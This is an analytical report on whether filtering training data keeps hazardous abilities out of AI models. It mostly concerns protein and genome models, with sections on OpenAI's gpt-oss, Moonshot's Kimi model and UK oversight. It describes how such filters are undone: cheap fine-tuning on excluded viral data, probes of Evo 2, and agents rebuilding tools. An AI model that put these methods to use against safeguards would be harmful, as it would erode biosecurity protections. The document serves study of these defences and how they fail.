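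Much of the disagreement arises because nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer. Wei was deciding whether filtering adds enough to a closed model that already has other protections. O'Brien's main concern was open models, where Anthropic's preferred classifiers are of little use. Filtering can be a poor use of Anthropic's resources and still be one of the best options for a company that publishes its weights. The problem with research tools applies in both cases, however, and O'Brien has come to take it more seriously in other work.

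For closed models, O'Brien proposed training a filtered model and then making two versions of it. Most people would use the filtered version, while registered scientists would get one trained further on the missing material. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion. They found that most of the gains from filtering come early, and infer that a developer could add the missing material fairly efficiently through further training, without starting again. They expect the same retraining to remain quite expensive for an attacker.

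O'Brien thought that a good study of how filtering changes with scale would answer many of the open questions. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to run one but lacked the computing power. Anthropic has the computing power, and its staff wrote or co-wrote all three of the newer studies of knowledge filtering discussed here. O'Brien said that Anthropic should publish the larger study if it had already done one internally.

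## The UK institute's test on protein models

Biological models are small enough for researchers to train filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, which makes it more affordable to study how the effects of filtering change with scale. AISI staff and outside colleagues ran such a study and published the results in October 2026. Their filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, but less than $80 of further training undid the filter's effect.

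### Why biological models are a separate case

Protein language models train on amino acid sequences, and genomic language models train on DNA. Refusal training, the standard safeguard for chatbots, is hard to apply to these models because users mostly enter sequences rather than questions.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers typically release these models with open weights, and their small size makes them easier to train, share and modify than leading language models. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any form of safeguard. Another study it cites found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source.

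The few developers who added a safeguard have mostly chosen filtering, which *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls the "de facto mitigation of choice". The developers of Evo 2, a genomic model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Both teams found that their models did poorly on virus-related tests, but this didn't show how easily somebody else could reverse the effect. The Report lists excluding pathogen data among the safeguards for biological tools, but warns that many of these safeguards lack thorough testing.

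### Twenty-three models

Maiwald and colleagues, a team of twelve, seven of whom work at AISI, built their test on ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models from Meta. They trained their own versions from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 49.5 million protein sequences from a public database. At each size up to 650 million parameters, they trained one unfiltered model and four filtered ones. At 3 billion, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the strictest filters, for a total of 23 models.

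Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did, and more.

| Proteins removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Protein data is easier to filter than text. The database records which organism each protein came from, so the team could look up most of what it wanted to remove without using a classifier. Missed documents and wrong labels, which were serious problems in the language-model studies, should matter much less. The experiment is therefore fairly close to a test of an ideal filter, and if the effect of an ideal filter does not last, better classifiers won't fix the problem.

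### Three tests of what a model knows about viruses

The simplest test is masked language modelling, the task the models train on. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and measured the probability the model gave to the correct one based on the rest of the protein. The error is in nats, and lower is better.

The second test, mutation effect prediction, is closer to practical use, since both vaccine designers and people trying to make a virus more harmful would want to know which mutations it could tolerate. Laboratories have made many small changes to proteins and measured the effect of each on stability or function. A protein language model can rank the same changes by how probable they are, without seeing any of the measurements. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the measured one, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The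 main benchmark contains 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

The third test is about how a protein folds, which can bring amino acids that are far apart on the chain into contact. The researchers used the model's internal activity to predict which pairs touch, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. The score was the share of the most confident predictions that were right.

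### What the filter took away

The table shows how the scores on viral proteins changed when the team removed all viral proteins but kept similar proteins from other organisms.

| Parameters | Error in predicting hidden amino acids | Mutation-effect correlation | Contact predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 nats | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | +0.019 nats | −0.002 | No material loss |
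| 150 million | +0.074 nats | −0.019 | −1.58 percentage points |
| 650 million | +0.125 nats | −0.068 | −1.70 percentage points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 nats | −0.124 | −2.80 percentage points |

An extra 0.173 nats means the largest model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 19% more amino acids. The drop of 0.124 in correlation is serious because the correlations are low even without filtering. On a subset of the viral measurements, the 3-billion-parameter model with the strictest filter scored 0.141, and the unfiltered one scored about 0.26, judging by the paper's figures. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes.

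Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins. The error in predicting hidden amino acids stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. This is a cleaner result than in any of the language-model studies, where performance on neighbouring subjects usually fell slightly.

The filter's effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 in correlation on viral proteins and the filtered one only 0.071, so filtering removed roughly two thirds of the improvement from increasing model size. On non-viral proteins, the two gained almost exactly the same amount. Stricter filtering also had more effect on larger models. Removing the similar proteins from other organisms made no measurable difference at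 8 million parameters, but at 3 billion it increased the loss in language modelling by about half.

The damage varied widely between virus families. The largest model's score for predicting mutation effects fell by 0.342 on Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. Only 6 of the 31 sets of viral measurements belong to that family, but they account for just over half of the total drop. It is also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues can be confident that the filter had an effect. The drop for Flaviviridae, which includes dengue, was 0.294, but that figure comes from only three sets of measurements, and its uncertainty range includes zero. The drop for the influenza family was just 0.018.

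Filtering reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models had learned most about them, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. When predicting a hidden amino acid in a retroviral protein, the largest unfiltered model narrowed the 20 possibilities to the equivalent of about three, compared with about five for the next best family.

The filter had a much smaller effect on officially listed dangerous pathogens than on other viruses that infect humans, which makes the overall result less reassuring. At 650 million parameters, it increased the error by 0.361 nats for unlisted human-infecting viruses, but by only 0.070 for listed ones and 0.008 for influenza A. The test's design may partly explain the influenza result. To ensure that the models had not memorized the answers, the team removed close relatives of the test proteins from all the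 training data, including relatives of more than 900 influenza proteins. Even the "unfiltered" models may therefore have been trained on rather little influenza data.

### Undoing the filter for under $80

To see how long the effect would last, the team trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins excluded from their original training data. A model counted as recovered once its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The slowest recovery, in language modelling at 3 billion parameters, took at most 24 exaFLOPs of computing (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations).

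An H100, a specialised AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training uses 34% of that, and that renting the chip costs $4 an hour:

- 989 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 336 trillion operations per second
- 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 336 trillion ≈ 71,400 seconds, or 19.8 hours
- 19.8 hours × $4 ≈ $79

The same arithmetic gives the other costs in this table. The ranges arise because the team tested the models only at intervals during the further training.

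| Parameters | Language modelling | Cost | Mutation effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The $79 is in some ways a high estimate. The language-modelling figures are for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses, the groups on which performance took longest to recover. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on the listed dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6. Recovering mutation effect prediction, the more useful ability, also cost less than a third of the $79.

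The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Larger models learned more from each step of further training, but they also had more to recover, so they needed more data and more computing for each piece of it. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models, where undoing a filter took a smaller share of the original training as models grew. Restoring a protein model with 40 billion parameters would cost about $1,100 if the cost rose in proportion to size from here, or about $14,000 if it rose with the square of the size. These are rough extrapolations from a few points, but an organised group could afford either sum.

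The cost of training a new model from scratch also limits how much protection filtering can give. Pretraining used about 240 times as much data as the further training, so at the same rates the 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000 to train from scratch. Even if nobody could undo the filtering, it would stop only people who lacked that money or the expertise to train the model. Anyone seeking an unfiltered ESM-2 needs neither, because Meta's original version had no viral filter and is free to download.

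The further training still left scores on some individual sets of viral measurements up to 0.136 below the unfiltered model's, a larger gap than the average loss from filtering. The restored models also became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, though this change was much smaller than the viral gap that the training closed. But the recovery seems to be more than superficial, because when the researchers then trained a restored model and an unfiltered one on laboratory measurements, the two finished within 0.001 of each other on held-out viral tests.

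The team also trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Still, the filtered model regained some of its lost performance by training on data that no virus filter would remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles had restored none of what filtering took away.

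### What the earlier Evo 2 studies could not show

Two teams had already attacked the filter in Evo 2, using the version with 7 billion parameters. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval. Before further training, the model's predictions of mutation effects in human viruses were close to useless, with a correlation of 0.034. After 28.9 hours of training on H100s, which costs about $116 at $4 an hour, the correlation was 0.164. After less than an hour of training on close relatives of a viral species it had not seen, the model predicted that species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. It improved little or not at all when the relatives were more distant.

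Wei and colleagues also report that some of the knowledge that seemed to be missing was already in the model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to Evo 2's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.159 without changing the weights. A similar probe predicted how deadly influenza strains were in mice, with a correlation of 0.46. They conclude that Evo 2 probably learned harmful knowledge despite the filter.

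That conclusion may be too strong. The team ran the same probes on Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on DNA. Evo 2 did 53% better on mutation effects and 77% better on influenza, which means that Llama's scores were still more than half of Evo 2's. Much of the signal must therefore come from the labelled examples used to fit the probe. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and say that their results do not show a real-world threat.

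Black and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and found a weaker recovery. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4. On held-out viruses, the model improved from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on harmless viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3.55. The model fine-tuned on human viruses also became slightly better than chance at recognising which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.59 where chance is 0.5. EVEscape, a tool built for that task, scored 0.8.

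Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as their benchmark, but it is a different kind of model with different training data, so the comparison cannot show whether 0.164 is a full recovery or a small part of one. Maiwald and colleagues had an unfiltered model at every size, with the same design and amount of training, so they could measure how much capability the filter had removed and when all of it had returned. The Evo 2 studies have the advantage of testing a real product with the filter its developers chose.

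The October result also complicates the International AI Safety Report's view that filtering suits broad domains better than narrow behaviours. Removing all viruses from the training data is about as broad as a filter on a protein model can reasonably be, and its effect was easy to undo. In biological models, a broader filter seems to remove more without making the removal last.

### How far the result reaches

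Maiwald and colleagues tested only one architecture, ESM-2, which is relatively weak on viral proteins. Filtering could remove more capability from a model that is stronger on them. They also trained their models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so the study may understate the effect of filtering on a fully trained model.

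The researchers trained each model only once, from one random starting point, or seed. A second run might give somewhat different figures, so small differences between model sizes are unreliable. The overall trend is more reliable because it appears in all three tests.

The test could overstate or understate durability. The team tried only one kind of attack, and others may be cheaper. Some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction, so supplying viral sequences might restore part of the ability without any training. However, the $79 figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. Leaving this out is reasonable for protein sequences, which are mostly public, but would be less so for other kinds of data.

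All three tests are proxies, and none measures the ability to cause harm. Nobody has established how much a given fall in correlation would hinder someone trying to design a dangerous virus. It is also unclear how much the recovery matters, because the ability it restores, that of an unfiltered ESM-2, may not have been very dangerous.

### Controlling the data instead

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them may also be necessary. They call their findings encouraging for controlling access to data. When they removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that a model needs data on a family to become good at it. If so, someone who could not get the data would have difficulty restoring the ability.

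*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed plan for such control. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each kind would probably add to a dangerous ability. The proposal is not independent support, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote it, the October study, and Black and colleagues' paper on their attack on Evo 2.

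| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Only for people with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
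| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the upper levels, researchers would work in secure computing environments. They would run their code there and take away only checked results. They could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, because scientists have sometimes waited months for access to genetic data under existing privacy rules. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

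The plan's main weakness as an answer to the October study is that it covers only newly created data. The sequences that restored the protein models were already public in 2021, so the plan would not have prevented the $79 attack. It also would not protect Evo 2 from anyone who uses existing genomes. The plan is meant to keep future laboratory measurements, which could be more informative, from becoming public.

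That depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' stated assumption that measurements of how viruses behave contribute more to dangerous abilities than viral sequences alone. The October study gives some reason to doubt this. Removing only sequences made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations, and putting the sequences back restored their performance. Measurements on non-viral proteins, which would stay at level 0, also improved the predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences.

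The rules would also need to apply abroad, since people in any country can use open data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that the United States and China together account for most of the models in its database, so an agreement that left out either country would not cover a large part of the field.

### Coding agents and the skill barrier

The $79 figure also applies only if the attacker knows how to fine-tune a protein model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and that undoing it has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write and run code could supply much of that skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents may help users restore abilities that developers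 filtered out. It adds that agents can already do some of the early work of choosing and operating biological tools.

This matters more for biological models than for large language models because the computing is so cheap. When an attack costs $79, expertise is probably the larger obstacle, and an agent that provides it removes most of the remaining protection. A developer can try to make the agent refuse such work, but the filter's protection then depends on the agent's safeguards.

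Agents could also weaken control over access to models. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), published the same day as the protein study, tests whether agents can re-create biological tools from limited public information. It explains that some developers hold back parts of a tool's method, design or data, partly to prevent misuse. If an agent can fill in the missing parts, keeping the original weights private achieves less. The institute expects agents to get better at this.

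Data from new experiments is harder to replace. An agent can rewrite missing code or repeat a training run, but it cannot work out thousands of laboratory measurements that a published paper leaves out. Somebody would have to redo the experiments, which requires equipment, materials and trained staff. This is the best argument for putting controls on new pathogen data.

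## How far these assessments shape what developers and regulators expect

Meta, Google and OpenAI reported filtering their training data before the International AI Safety Report or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published anything favourable about filtering as a defence against misuse, so the assessments did not start the practice. It is harder to tell whether they have since made it stricter or more common, because developers change their methods for many reasons and rarely explain which one mattered.

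### Citation, advice and shared research

An assessment can influence developers and regulators openly, when they cite it. The citation would most obviously appear in a company's safety framework, a code of practice, a public consultation or a model card (the document that describes a new model and its tests). Citations are easy to check, but they may only support decisions that had already been made.

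AISI can also advise developers directly. While testing a company's model, its staff could privately tell the company that its filter is too weak. Such advice would reach some developers much more than others. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

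Developers and assessors may also agree because they read the same research. Suppose a company starts filtering after reading *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind the Report's tenfold claim, and the Report praises filtering on the basis of the same study. The company would then seem to be following the Report, although it would have started filtering anyway.

In several of their citations, the assessors were describing what developers already did. The Report cites OpenAI's research on gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute pointed to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta as companies that had looked into filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as evidence that filtering is common in commercial models.

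### What came first

Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 describes removing websites that contained adult content, a lot of personal information or other material that Meta ranked as harmful. Google's March 2025 report on Gemma 3 describes filtering to reduce unsafe answers and remove personal data. These filters differ from one that removes virology protocols, so they only weakly support the claim by Maiwald and colleagues that developers widely filter out dual-use knowledge. OpenAI came closer to describing such a filter in August 2024, when it listed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the material it filtered for GPT-4o.

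| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The interim Report covers only unlearning as a way to remove hazardous abilities |
| July 2024 | Meta describes its filters for Llama 3; US federal guidance suggests checking training data for information on such weapons |
| August 2024 | OpenAI describes its filters for GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | The first full Report warns that suppressed abilities can return |
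| March 2025 | Google describes its filters for Gemma 3 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists training-data filtering as an example of a safeguard |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss |
| 8 August 2025 | *Deep Ignorance* appears |
| 19 August 2025 | Anthropic publishes its filtering experiment |
| 29 August 2025 | AISI ranks filtering among the most important techniques for open-weight models |
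| November 2025 | The Report states that filtering methods "show promise" |
| February 2026 | The Report calls filtering "effective" against some abilities |

*Deep Ignorance* appeared four weeks after the EU Code and three days after gpt-oss, so its publication cannot have prompted either. Its researchers could have shared drafts earlier, but OpenAI had been filtering weapons information for at least a year by then.

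Anthropic published its experiment eleven days after *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic must have started before then, because comparing several classifiers and pretraining models on the filtered data takes far longer than eleven days. At least two teams were therefore testing the same idea at about the same time, as one would expect if the idea was already familiar in the field.

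The January 2025 edition of the Report appeared early enough to influence both the EU Code and gpt-oss. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, also chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. But for removing harmful abilities, the January edition referred readers to unlearning. At most, it might have influenced the Code indirectly, by convincing the drafters that safeguards added after training are fragile and so leading them to conclude that developers should keep hazardous material out of the training data from the start.

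Bengio had a role in both the Report and the Code, so shared expertise is a more natural explanation than citation for why both mention filtering. For the same reason, the two mentions are not fully independent.

### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, in particular hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the same month as the interim Report, so the Report is very unlikely to have inspired those filters.

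OpenAI disclosed more about its attacks on the finished model. In the paper on worst-case risks that the Report cites, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

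These tests measure what an attacker could get out of the model, whatever safeguards it started with. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore did not depend much on the filter. If the attacked versions were no more dangerous than o3, the release was defensible by OpenAI's own standard even if the filter had no effect.

Just over three weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute complained about undisclosed filtering methods, and the complaint was fair in this case. OpenAI had named the subject of its filter and reported attacks on the whole model. To judge the filter itself, an outsider would also need to know how much data it removed, how often it made mistakes and how a comparable model performed without the filter.

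Developers have some reason to withhold details of their filtering, because a list of removed documents would help anyone who wanted to train the removed knowledge back into a model. But a company could publish its filter's error rates, the share of data it removed, and scores for models trained with and without the filter, none of which would help an attacker find the documents.

### Moonshot's comparison

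In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, published a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and its reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The company kept the model's general programming skills and planned to publish its weights by 4 November.

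Moonshot tested how well K3.1 Pro could find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards, so the points it missed doubled from 9.5 to 19. It still did very well and outperformed its predecessor. Removing the data slowed the growth in hacking ability between models but did not reverse it.

It is also unclear whether this was pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. If K3's pretraining data included the hacking material, leaving that material out of later training would not remove what K3 had learned. The "training corpus" might include K3's pretraining data, but Moonshot would then have needed to pretrain a second enormous model for its comparison. Further training one base model in two ways would have been much cheaper and seems more likely.

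The difference matters for tamper resistance because a model that learned about hacking in pretraining but then missed some practice might catch up quickly once someone gives it that practice. The two scores describe the model as Moonshot built it, before any such extra practice.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative to other models, so each open release can be better at hacking than the last and still meet it, provided some other model is better.

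China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools only the week before. That is too little time to retrain and test a model of this size, though Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming. AISI's ranking and the 2026 Report came early enough to have influenced Moonshot, but so did a great deal of public alarm about AI and hacking. The timing is also consistent with other explanations, such as concern among Moonshot's own staff.

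### Filtering as a reason to release a model

The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. It does not name these developers, but those who build biological models are likely candidates. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of open-weight models such as Evo 2.

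That justification works only if the missing knowledge is hard to restore, and AISI's protein test gives reason to doubt that it is. A developer of a similar model therefore cannot justify a release just by showing that the filtered version does badly on viral proteins.

A developer could still argue that the restored ability is not very dangerous, or that people can already get it elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filtered model scores 30% on a test of hazardous biology, an attacker raises this to 58% for $80, and the best open model already available scores 57%. A serious attacker would use the version that scores 58%, so the 30% score understates the ability they would have. The release still adds little risk because the existing open model scores almost as well, and the developer could have made almost the same case without a filter.

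*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study also make a comparison that fits only some release decisions. Both compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, where an attacker can modify either. This is the right comparison if the developer would have published the weights anyway, and in that case even a weak filter is a gain. But if the developer would otherwise have kept the model on its own servers, the relevant comparison is between a filtered open model and an unfiltered closed one. The closed model may be safer, because its developer can still monitor it and block fine-tuning. Filtering could therefore increase the overall risk if it leads a company to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

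This is less of a concern for small biological models, which developers usually publish anyway, than for leading language models, where companies choose between the two.

### Researchers who are also assessors

AISI helped carry out *Deep Ignorance* before ranking filtering so highly, and it also helps run the Report. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues lists a secretariat of eight people from AISI and five from Mila. Even an administrative role gives AISI a closer connection to the Report than other governments' institutes have.

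Stephen Casper is the clearest individual link. He co-led the study, writes for the Report, and is a lead writer of Singapore AISI's review of research priorities, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Sören Mindermann, the other named lead writer of the Consensus, is also in the Report's writing group, and Bengio is on the Consensus's steering committee. The Report, AISI and the Singapore Consensus all treat filtering as promising, but because of this overlap, their agreement is closer to the view of one group of experts than to three separate judgements.

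The overlap is public but easy to miss because sources list different affiliations for Casper. The University of Oxford announcement of *Deep Ignorance* lists the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the November update lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Singapore Consensus lists Harvard. Researchers often change jobs or hold two at once, so the differences aren't improper. But someone who checked the affiliations of the update's writing group would see nobody from AISI.

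There are good replies to the suspicion that this group has been grading its own work. Anyone can compare the names on the study with those on the Report. The Report's outside panel gave technical feedback on the November update, and that update's paragraph on filtering consists mostly of reasons for doubt, which suggests it was not meant to promote the method. However, panel members had a whole document to read and may not have checked that paragraph against the original study. A similar review three months later did not catch the Report's overstated tenfold claim.

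Excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude the people who know best where filtering fails, because they have pretrained filtered models themselves, and few of them work outside large companies. As a simple compromise, when a writer's colleague worked on a study, another writer could draft the passages about it, and the text could mention the connection next to the claim.

The protein study is the best evidence of AISI's good faith, because AISI published it even though the result counted against its earlier ranking of a method it had recommended. In the summary on AISI's website, Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable against fine-tuning with modest computational resources". The study does not replace an independent repeat of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, because it tested a different kind of model and AISI staff worked on both studies.

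The partners in *Deep Ignorance* also presented it differently. In its article, EleutherAI warns that the other institutions may not share the views expressed there. Oxford's announcement called the work "a major advance for global AI governance", but the study tested 6.9-billion-parameter models and had not yet changed how anyone governs AI. Busy officials are more likely to read a press release than the paper's discussion of its limits.

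### What British MPs have asked for

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. Its official listing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence that afternoon. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, had appeared on an earlier panel. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind appeared between the two, and MPs asked the companies how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

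In an unconfirmed quotation circulating online, Sarah Edwards, a Labour member of the committee, asks at an October hearing with AISI why developers need to train models on everything. The official pages confirm the hearing, the witnesses and her membership, but do not give her words. In the online version, she was thinking of models for public services, which might need only a narrow range of knowledge. Building such a specialised model is a different policy from removing one dangerous subject from a general model.

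The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's own conclusions focus on powers and evidence. Its November report identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release", a term that fits publishing a model's weights. Others are the lack of safety evidence before release and of independent checks on companies' claims.

Filtering could help fill the first of these gaps, but unless the other two are also filled, nobody would know whether a particular filter worked. The committee also notes that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, which means AISI's opinion of filtering has no legal force.

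### The risk of a box to tick

If filtering becomes a formal expectation, its wording will matter a great deal. If developers only had to report whether they removed hazardous material from their pretraining data, the answer would be "yes" for both Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance*, even though the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the measurable hazardous knowledge than Anthropic's did. A company that deleted every page containing the word "anthrax" could also answer "yes".

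Such a rule might also displace better safeguards. A developer with a limited safety budget could spend it on the filter that the code mentions and skip the adversarial fine-tuning that would reveal the filter's weakness. The rule would also be slow to change. It would not be updated just because a researcher came to doubt his own paper, as O'Brien later did. A rule written in early 2026 from the Report's most favourable sentence would already have looked outdated for biological models by October.

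But assessors can also do harm by waiting. If AISI had said nothing about filtering until somebody repeated *Deep Ignorance* at full scale, companies would have trained and released many models in the meantime. Open models follow closed ones so closely that a recommendation made a year late could come too late for a generation of important models.

AISI did not need conclusive evidence to encourage developers to try filtering in August 2025, because the method required few resources and had few good alternatives. It would have been unreasonable, though, to treat filtering as proof that a model was safe to publish.

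A better rule would specify results and leave the method to the developer. It could be based on how much hazardous ability returns after an attacker spends $100, $10,000 or $100,000 on fine-tuning, and on how the restored model compares with models already available. A developer could meet the rule by filtering, by using some other method or by not publishing the weights. The rule would become harder to meet as attacks got cheaper, without anyone having to rewrite it.

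Small developers might struggle to run such tests, which require hazardous data and people who know how to use it safely. AISI or another institute could run the tests for them. The evaluators would have to vary their attacks and keep some secret, since a developer that knew the exact test could build a model to withstand that attack and little else.
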